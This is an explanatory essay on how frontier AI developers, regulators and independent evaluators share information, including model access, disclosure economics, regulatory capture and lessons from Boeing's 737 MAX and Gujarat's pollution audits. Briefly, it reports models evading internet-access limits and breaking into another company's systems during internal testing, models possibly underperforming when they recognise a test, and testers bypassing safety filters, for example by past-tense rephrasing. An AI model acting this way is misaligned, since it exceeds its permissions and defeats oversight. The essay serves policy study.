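# Relations between frontier AI developers, regulators and independent researchers

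## Who the parties are and what each can see

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Governments try to oversee these companies and scientists try to study their models, but both learn much of what they know from the companies themselves. This is usually called information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. In recent years the parties have tried to narrow the gap through arrangements such as government testing bodies, disclosure laws and agreements with outside evaluators. Many of these depend on the companies' consent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, most risk-management measures were still voluntary in February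 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

### The four parties

Developers hold the models, and they mostly want credibility from outsiders. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), gives three reasons for letting third parties assess a model: to build confidence in safety claims, to add independence of method and to bring in extra expertise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out commercial reasons too in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A credible outside review can reassure business customers, help to win government contracts and perhaps serve as evidence in court. Developers would like these benefits without losing trade secrets or delaying a release.

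Government bodies include lawmakers, regulators and technical institutes that test models. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one of these technical institutes and has no regulatory powers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science started in November 2024 as a network of safety institutes and took its present name in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States, cooperate on testing methods. Governments want evidence early enough to act on it, and they can help developers in return. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (now CAISSI), non-public versions of the filters that guard their models. The government testers found ways through the filters, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards.

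Independent scientists and evaluators work at universities and at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. A third-party evaluator belongs to neither the developer nor the state. Scientists and evaluators want access to models, enough time and computing power to test them, and freedom to publish. Taking part in an evaluation does not guarantee these things. In a joint government exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record of Kenya running a model itself. They count an evaluator as independent only if it can judge and publish without undue influence, can run and repeat its own tests, and can keep doing so over time.

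Civil society includes advocacy groups, policy institutes and others who speak for people outside the industry. They want published information and, often, binding rules. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Most civil society groups have no access to developers' internal information, so they rely on what others publish. For instance, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, based its call for Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory on a report by METR.

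### What the developer knows

Bengio and colleagues treat information asymmetry as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk, along with gaps in scientific understanding, market failures and slow institutions. They begin with training data, where companies usually limit what they disclose about their datasets and how they acquired and processed them. This matters for safety as well as copyright, because filtering the data can keep a model from learning dangerous information, for example about biological threats. An outsider who does not know what the developer filtered out has less idea what to test for.

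Developers also know how a model did on their internal tests and which safety problems came up during development. Outsiders tend to get a summary. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

During internal testing, OpenAI models got round limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite this as a case where weak internal controls failed before the models had received meaningful independent scrutiny. Patchy incident reporting also means that nobody outside a company can tell how well its precautions work in practice.

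The largest blind spot may be internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, often before release. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the missing facts into capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Some of its questions are very basic, such as whether the models run for minutes or days without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who in the company may use the models and for what.

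Records of ordinary use are also hard to get, and Bengio and colleagues note that this holds back research on how chatbots and AI companions affect people. A sceptical scientist can't just repeat the developer's work either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held.

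There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors and push them to move faster. A detailed description of a safety filter helps people who want to evade it. Chat logs contain whatever users typed, which may include medical or family matters. Governments withhold information for similar reasons. UK AISI reports that its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but would still hold back test data on weapons and cyberattacks.

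Outsiders can't distinguish this kind of secrecy from secrecy that hides something, such as the use of unlicensed training data, an example Bengio and colleagues give. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors read the confidential material and publish conclusions others can rely on. That seems better than publishing everything, but much then depends on who the auditor is and on what terms it works.

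Even developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and they cannot give a robust numerical assurance that it will avoid a particular harm. If a company handed over every file it has, some safety questions would still be open until someone ran another experiment.

### Sharing, access and advice

Three kinds of relationship connect the parties. One is information sharing, in which a developer passes on facts it already holds. An AI company does this when it publishes a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. Developers can also share information confidentially. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that they use a secure channel to report safety-critical information, including any theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

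Access lets an outsider look for itself, as when an evaluator receives a login to an unreleased model. The developer no longer chooses every fact the outsider learns, although it may still choose what the outsider can examine.

Advice is about what someone should do. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave advice when they reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did about thirty civil society organisations. The writers kept full discretion over the text. A government that relies on advice from the best-informed party gains knowledge but risks regulatory capture, in which its decisions come to favour the firms it regulates.

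### What each kind of access can settle

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted the usual vocabulary for access from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, an evaluator can also inspect the model's weights and activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and internal test results. More recent proposals extend this to staff interviews, logs and incident reports, especially for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access meant to be close to an employee's.

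If an evaluator asks a new model for help growing a dangerous virus and the model refuses, the evaluator can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model is unable to help or a safeguard is stopping it. If the model is able to help, anyone who defeats the safeguard or steals the weights can get that help.

After a refusal, an evaluator with black-box access can rephrase the request. This sometimes works; researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. One correct, detailed answer shows that the model can do the task, but a thousand refusals are much weaker evidence that it can't, since no finite set of questions covers everything a user might type. The evaluator also may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the question.

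A developer can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a real limit in ability without giving access to the model's internals. It can provide a version without the training that makes the model refuse, let the evaluator switch the filters off, or share the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count each of these as black-box access. The evaluator is still sampling outputs, though, and a model may recognise a test and underperform.

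White-box access allows a more direct experiment. The evaluator trains the model further on a small number of examples, then repeats the request. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a little extra training brought harmful behaviour back. If the model now gives competent help that the examples did not contain, it already had the ability. If it still fails, the evidence that it lacks the ability is much stronger, though not conclusive. The evaluator can also examine the activations to see whether the model represents the relevant knowledge. For example, Casper and colleagues say that if no classifier can tell from a model's internals whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model does not pander to the user's politics than any number of sample chats. They concede that such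 methods are imperfect.

The evaluator also needs documents, logs and access to staff to learn what the company does with the model. Training records may show whether the developer removed virology papers from the data. Internal results may show how an earlier version answered the same question. Usage logs could show that someone has already obtained the forbidden help, and staff can explain why the company judged the model safe anyway. But an evaluator with only documents cannot run tests and has to take the records largely on trust.

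The kinds of access complement one another, and disagreement is mostly about how much to demand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it yields evidence about how the actual system behaves and carries less risk than deeper access. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on dangerous capabilities, warn, for example, that an evaluator who serves several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of this, since developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors. They add that the weights can stay on the developer's servers while outsiders run tests through an interface or on site.

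In 2024, the publicly known voluntary audits of leading models involved black-box access and limited documentation. Some evaluators have since had more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The terms for types of access are still unsettled. Casper and colleagues class further training of a model as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box if the evaluator supplies only the data. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a note from an expert meeting held by the British security think tank, reports that there is still no shared working definition of access. A company's statement that it "gave access" therefore means little unless readers also know which tests the evaluator could run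 and for how long. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

### Questions to ask of any arrangement

The depth of access is one term of a bargain, and the other terms can matter as much. Six questions bring them out.

- Who grants access, and can they take it back? An evaluator who needs the same company's permission next year has a reason to be careful this year.
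- On what legal basis? A statute, a contract and a chief executive's public promise bind a company to very different degrees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.
- Who chooses the outsider, and who pays? METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research* page, but companies have provided access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). Donations fill part of the gap. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as unpredictable and insufficient, and would have developers pay into a common fund.
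- Who edits the findings? Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and whether it appears. A redaction right is narrower and lets the developer remove specified confidential information. Charnock and colleagues, writing on embedded assessments, would give the developer only the redaction right and have the evaluator declare whether the cuts affect its conclusions.
- Who receives them? A company's board or a regulator may get the full text while the public gets a summary, or nothing.
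- What follows from a bad finding? *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) records little consensus on how anyone should act on the results of outside assessments. A serious concern might go to a senior employee, to the board or to a government body, and a body without regulatory powers, such as UK AISI, cannot order the company to fix it.

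## How a regulator's position changes when the firm knows more

A regulator who knows less than a company can still learn from what the company chooses to show. Economists studied this kind of disclosure in the early 1980s, using models of sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who don't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a monopoly seller. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a wider class of "persuasion games", in which one party tries to influence a decision by selecting the data the other sees. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing its regulator. Both found that if the informed party can prove what it knows at no cost, it ends up voluntarily revealing everything.

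### Why silence unravels

Suppose a developer has tested its AI model and knows the model's risk score, a number from 0 (safest) to 100. The regulator knows only that every score in that range is equally likely. The developer can prove its score or stay silent, but it can't lie, and it wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible.

If every developer stays silent, the regulator's best estimate of each one's score is the average, 50. Any developer with a score below 50, such as 30, would do better by proving it, so all of these developers disclose.

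The regulator now knows that a silent developer has a score between 50 and 100, so it raises its estimate for silent developers to 75. This gives developers between 50 and 75 a reason to disclose too. Once they do, the estimate rises to 87.5, then to 93.75, and each further round halves the remaining distance to 100. Eventually only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the regulator treats silence as a score of 100. Economists call this unravelling. These rounds don't have to take place, since a developer who can follow the reasoning will disclose at once.

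The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller truthfully states that a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Likewise, if a developer proves only that its score is "below 40", a regulator should treat the score as 40. Buyers can reason this way without any past experience with the seller, as long as they know what the seller wants and that the seller knows what is in the box.

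Milgrom's proof is shorter. No developer will accept an estimate that is higher, and therefore worse, than its true score, because it could prove the score instead. So every estimate is at or below the truth. But a regulator who reasons correctly is right on average, so some estimates can be too low only if others are too high. Every estimate must therefore equal the true score.

Milgrom required the decision-maker to respond sensibly to any report that arrives. This rules out the case in which the regulator ignores all reports, developers therefore have no reason to report, and neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. For real regulators, this is a substantial requirement. If a government body ignores silence or can't act on it, developers can stay silent without consequence.

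### When the developer may have nothing to show

In practice, companies withhold plenty of bad news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers do this even when the information would not affect their firm's future earnings. One of his explanations is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that investors who hear nothing must wonder whether the manager is ignorant or hiding something.

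Suppose now that a developer in the example has evidence of its score only with probability q. Otherwise it has none, perhaps because it never ran the test, and it can't prove that it has none. Developers with good scores, meaning those below some cut-off, still disclose, and those with scores above it stay silent. If x is the cut-off divided by 100, the regulator's estimate for a silent developer must also be x, because a developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between proving its score and staying silent.

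Two groups of developers are silent:

- A share 1 − q of all developers have no evidence. Their average score, on the scale from 0 to 1, is 1/2.
- A share q(1 − x) have evidence but score above the cut-off. Their average is halfway between x and 1, or (1 + x)/2.

The estimate for silence is the average over both groups, weighted by size:

x = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − x)(1 + x)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − x)]

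The top of the fraction simplifies to (1 − qx²)/2 and the bottom to 1 − qx. Multiplying out gives

qx² − 2x + 1 = 0

This has two solutions, (1 + √(1 − q))/q and (1 − √(1 − q))/q. The one with the plus sign is greater than 1, which is off the scale, so

x = (1 − √(1 − q))/q

Jiang's Duke University lecture slides, *Module 4* (2025), derive the general condition for any distribution of values. The formula above is the case where all scores are equally likely.

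If q = 0.75, then x = (1 − √0.25)/0.75, or two thirds. Developers with evidence of a score above about 67 stay silent, and the regulator estimates the score of every silent developer at 67. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no evidence, 50 prove scores below 67, and 25 hide scores above it. The hidden scores average 83 and the untested models average 50, so the average across all silent developers is 67.

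So the developers with the worst results look better than they are, at the expense of those who really have nothing to show. The regulator is right about the silent developers as a group but can't tell which are which. The size of the problem depends on how likely a developer is to hold evidence:

| Chance that a developer holds evidence | Score above which it stays silent | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
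| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 59 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 67 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 76 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 91 | 10% | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the cut-off approaches 100 and full disclosure returns. This supports a duty to test. If legislators require every developer to run a given test, and the regulator can confirm that the test took place, then not having run it is no longer a possible reason for silence. The regulator can draw the harsh conclusion without seeing the result. A duty to publish would secure disclosure more directly, but a duty to test achieves much of the same effect and exposes less confidential material.

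Jiang also shows that a better reputation leads to less disclosure. If the regulator starts with a higher opinion of developers in general, it judges silence less harshly, and developers withhold results they would otherwise have proved. Bad news from other sources has the opposite effect. A damaging report about one company's model could lower the regulator's opinion of silent competitors enough that some of them would rather publish a mediocre result than stay silent.

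Disclosure can also harm the developer, for instance by revealing a trade secret. Jiang analyzes this case with Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model. In the risk-score example, suppose every developer holds evidence but publishing it does as much damage as 10 extra points of risk. Developers above 80 then stay silent, and the regulator puts them at 90. A developer at exactly 80 does equally well either way, because publishing is equivalent to being scored 90. Jiang takes the model to imply that more competition leads to less disclosure, because secrets are worth more when competitors can use them. If so, competition between frontier developers discourages voluntary disclosure even when every company knows its own results.

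### What the argument takes for granted

The pressure to disclose works only if the developer can prove its score. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim "our model got 12 of these 200 questions right" is like the diamond's weight if an outsider can rerun the test. "Our model can't help anyone build a weapon" is much closer to the doctor's claim. If the regulator can't check a claim, a developer with a bad score can make the same claim as one with a good score, so the regulator learns little from either a claim or silence. The best theoretical reason for giving outsiders access to models is that it makes the developer's statements checkable.

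Grossman proposes a warranty as a substitute for proof when proof is too expensive. A car buyer can't verify the quality of construction but can see whether the car breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. A seller who offers less than full cover reveals that the car is poor. A developer could make a similar promise about harm from its model. But a company bankrupted by the harm couldn't keep that promise, so a warranty would do little to distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones when the feared loss exceeds everything the company owns.

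Milgrom concedes that his main result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the decision-maker can check every statement, including "I have reported everything I know". He then considers a decision-maker who can take in only a limited number of facts. The informed party reports the most favourable ones, and the decision-maker assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A regulator can reason this way about a developer's safety tests only if it knows how many were run. If it knows that the developer ran forty and the system card covers ten, a sensible regulator would assume that the other thirty went no better than the worst of the ten.

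The developer also needs to know how its own model scores. AI companies can't always predict how their models will behave, and some might prefer not to find out. Requiring developers to test their models helps, but only with dangers that someone has thought to test for.

Grossman used the theory to argue against disclosure laws. If proof is free, sellers will disclose anyway. A broad duty to reveal everything "material" may then do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits will disclose so much that buyers can't find the important parts. He urged extreme caution about this conclusion where disclosure is costly. He also allowed that a disclosure law appears to help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Regulators of frontier AI are often in this position. They can't ask about a strange behaviour that appeared during training if they have never heard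 of it. Grossman's argument therefore doesn't defeat the case for some mandatory disclosure, though his warning about excess is still a good one.

### Which routes to capture need a knowledge gap

So far we have assumed that the regulator wants only the truth. Theories of regulatory capture drop this assumption, or explain how a regulator who starts with good intentions ends up serving the industry. We can test whether these theories depend on the developer knowing more than the regulator by asking whether capture would still happen if the regulator could open any of the developer's files and understand it immediately.

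Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries as a rule obtain the regulation they live under and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article became the standard source for the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it. In his account, firms acquire regulation in a political market much as they would buy any other product, and they can use it to keep out competitors. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that producers win because they are a compact group and can act together more easily than scattered consumers can. They can lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office.

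Full knowledge would not protect a regulator from this kind of capture, because the pressure comes through politics. The ignorance in Stigler's account is mostly that of consumers, so publishing information about developers might do more against such capture than passing it confidentially to an official.

Stigler's claim is too sweeping. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of his article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version, in which rules that are good for safety on balance can still favour big firms. Large drug companies can pay for the trials that American regulators require far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. Costly safety tests for AI could have the same effect.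 The tests might still be worth having, but support from the largest developers would be weak evidence that they were acting in the public interest.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes how companies can gain influence over American agencies by overwhelming them with information. These agencies must consider the comments they receive when they write rules. A court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so officials can't safely disregard any comment, while companies face no penalty for sending too much. Long technical submissions use up the agency's time and drive out public interest groups that lack the resources to read and answer them, leaving the agency to negotiate mainly with industry.

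Wagner's route does need an unusual kind of knowledge gap, in which the regulator has the documents but lacks the staff and time to make sense of them. If a developer responded to a demand for openness with a million pages of logs, a real regulator would be worse off, though our imaginary one, who understands every file immediately, would not. This is close to Grossman's worry about excessive disclosure, except that Wagner's companies may benefit from the confusion. Disclosure rules should therefore also require a summary and penalise misleading ones.

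James Kwak, another legal scholar, proposed a third explanation in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Regulators may come to favour an industry without pressure or bribery, because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same social circles. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American financial regulators shared the bankers' faith in markets and financial innovation. Kwak thinks status and personal ties made that outlook easier to accept.

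Cultural capture could affect even a perfectly informed regulator, because knowing all the facts about a model does not settle how much risk the public should bear. But a knowledge gap makes capture more likely. An official who can't assess a technical argument has to decide whom to trust, and may be tempted to trust a brilliant former colleague at a famous laboratory. Kwak's theory is difficult to apply because cultural capture looks very much like honest persuasion, and a regulator who agrees with a developer may have heard a good argument. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the regulator also takes the industry's critics seriously and ever changes its mind in their favour.

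Closing the knowledge gap would therefore help a great deal against Wagner's kind of capture, somewhat against Kwak's and hardly at all against Stigler's. Some ways of closing it could make capture more likely, because an official who spends every day inside a company will learn more about its models but may also make friends there.

### Letting the firm write the plan

Regulators usually tell firms either what to do or what result to achieve. For example, a rule might require a particular filter on a factory chimney, or it might limit the pollution that comes out. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that neither approach works well when the regulator doesn't know which methods are best, perhaps because firms differ too much for a single method to suit them all, and can't easily measure the result. They suggest regulating the firm's planning instead.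 The firm must study its own risks, write a plan to control them and keep records, and the state (or someone acting for it) checks that it does.

Food safety is one of their main examples. Under the HACCP system, a food producer identifies the points in its process where contamination could occur, sets limits at each point, monitors them and records what it does when something goes wrong, so an inspector doesn't need to know in advance how every factory should make its food. Frontier AI seems to meet the same conditions, since methods change quickly and nobody can measure the risk of a rare disaster directly.

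One objection to letting developers write their own plans is that they have the most to gain from weak ones. A developer could choose thresholds its models will never reach, or produce an impressive document that its engineers ignore. The inspector can confirm that the developer followed its plan but may not know enough to see that the plan is bad.

Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms may plan badly or write plans they don't follow, so they don't think planning can replace government oversight. The state can specify what a plan must contain, inspect the records and penalise firms that don't carry it out. A regulator with several plans can also compare them and ask why one company tests for a danger that another omits. The alternatives demand even more of the regulator, who would have to know the right method or be able to measure the outcome. In the risk-score example, a planning duty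 that includes tests and records also raises q, so a company that stays silent about a result can no longer claim to have none.

This reply works well for food, where outbreaks of illness eventually expose a useless plan. It is weaker for harms that might happen only once, or that nobody could trace to a particular model. Preventing those harms depends more on the checking, and the checker's incentives matter a lot, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat later showed. The checker need not be a civil servant. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), for example, leaves open whether public or private bodies should license AI agents.

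### Adding a public interest group

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Tripartism* (1991) that regulators and firms often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every breach. But cooperation depends on discretion and repeated contact, which also make it easier for firms to capture the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute, so it could act if the regulator won't.

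This helps against Stigler's kind of capture in two ways: the industry now has to win over two bodies, and the public gains an organised representative with access to the facts. It should also help against cultural capture, since it brings in someone with a different outlook. It helps less against a flood of documents, because an advocacy group will normally have fewer technical staff than the regulator. The group also sees only what the regulator can see. If a developer tells the regulator nothing, the group learns nothing either, although it can press the regulator to draw the proper conclusion from the silence.

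A company might also capture the group that watches the regulator, perhaps through donations, or the group might reject sensible compromises to please its supporters. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's seat contestable, so that a group that becomes too friendly with industry, or too rigid, risks losing it to a rival. This is reasonable where several competent groups exist. In frontier AI, few groups have the expertise, and some of those may depend on the companies for access or on the same small set of donors.

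Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Ayres and Braithwaite would give the group's members, as well as its leaders, access to the regulator's information so that the members can judge how well their representatives are doing. But each additional person who sees details of safety filters or tests for weapons knowledge increases the risk of a leak, and a developer that shares such material voluntarily may stop if it expects the material to be passed on. A government could restrict access to a few cleared representatives and make the developer's reporting compulsory. The group could then still negotiate and sue, but its members would have to trust their representatives' account of much of the material.

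## Boeing, Gujarat's pollution auditors and resident bank examiners

An aircraft maker knows its designs far better than government engineers do, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing pays these employees, whom it calls authorized representatives, but they act for the FAA when they check whether a design complies with the rules. This delegation goes further than the planning duty that Coglianese and Lazer describe, because the firm also supplies the inspector.

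### What Boeing's representatives did not pass on

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger, repositioned engines made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

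*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 18-month investigation, which drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and blamed both Boeing and the FAA, which they described as captured. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Readers can discount the staff's harsher judgements, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

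In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees decided, with the agreement of an authorized representative, to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because presenting it as new might lead to more demanding certification and pilot training.

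In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA. That June, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about how faulty sensor readings could affect MCAS. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

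Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it would have had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Across Southwest's firm orders and options, the cuts would have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

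Some omissions broke no rule. Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to share the documents that recorded the 10-second response. The FAA therefore depended on people inside Boeing to volunteer the information.

However, more information might not have been enough. Career FAA officials documented cases in which their managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. This is closer to political and cultural capture than to ignorance.

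### What Congress changed, and what applies to AI

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new representative a manufacturer selects. Company supervisors who interfere with a representative's work face civil penalties, and a manufacturer can't forbid its representatives to contact the FAA directly. Makers of large passenger aircraft must also give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that, like MCAS, can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew.

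The law kept delegation, though, and manufacturers still pay the representatives. An expert panel created under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings.

Like Boeing's representatives, the safety staff at a frontier developer can see almost everything but work for a company that loses money if they delay a launch. If a government ever lets developers' employees certify models on its behalf, it should give them the protections in the 2020 law from the start. The MCAS redesign is relevant too, because developers often change a model or its safeguards after outsiders have tested it. The outsiders need to hear about such changes, and the developer shouldn't be the only judge of which ones are important.

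The FAA also had advantages that most bodies overseeing AI lack. It had detailed airworthiness standards, and no airliner could enter service without its certificate. It could ground the whole fleet, as it did three days after the second crash. Crashes are obvious, and investigators can usually trace their causes. Delegation still went badly wrong under those conditions, so a government with no agreed standards for AI should be even more cautious about delegating.

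### An experiment with pollution auditors

An outsider hired in place of the firm's employees also has a reason to please the firm if they hope for another contract. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited the plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and air emissions, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification over inaccurate reports.

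In practice, a plant could shop around for a favourable report. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on the grounds that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

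The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
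| Size of the fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |

The colleges usually took their readings within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, at the same places in the plant. They never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

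To set the accuracy payments, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings to put all the pollutants on a common scale. They averaged the water and air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

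Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from selecting more honest auditors.

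Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions. Truthful reports put those plants at real risk of punishment, because the regulator could order a plant's closure or have its electricity cut off, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

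### Which parts of the reform would work for AI

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Re-checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

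Gujarat's experience is useful for judging plans to pay AI evaluators from a common fund. Under the plan that Tech Policy Press published, companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and each evaluator would have to move to a different developer after a set period. Gujarat's old system also had a rotation rule, but false reporting was still widespread while plants could choose the next auditor. The fund's control over appointments is therefore probably more valuable than the rotation. The plan also calls for a second person to review the evaluators' work, but having a separate organisation repeat some of the tests would be a stronger check.

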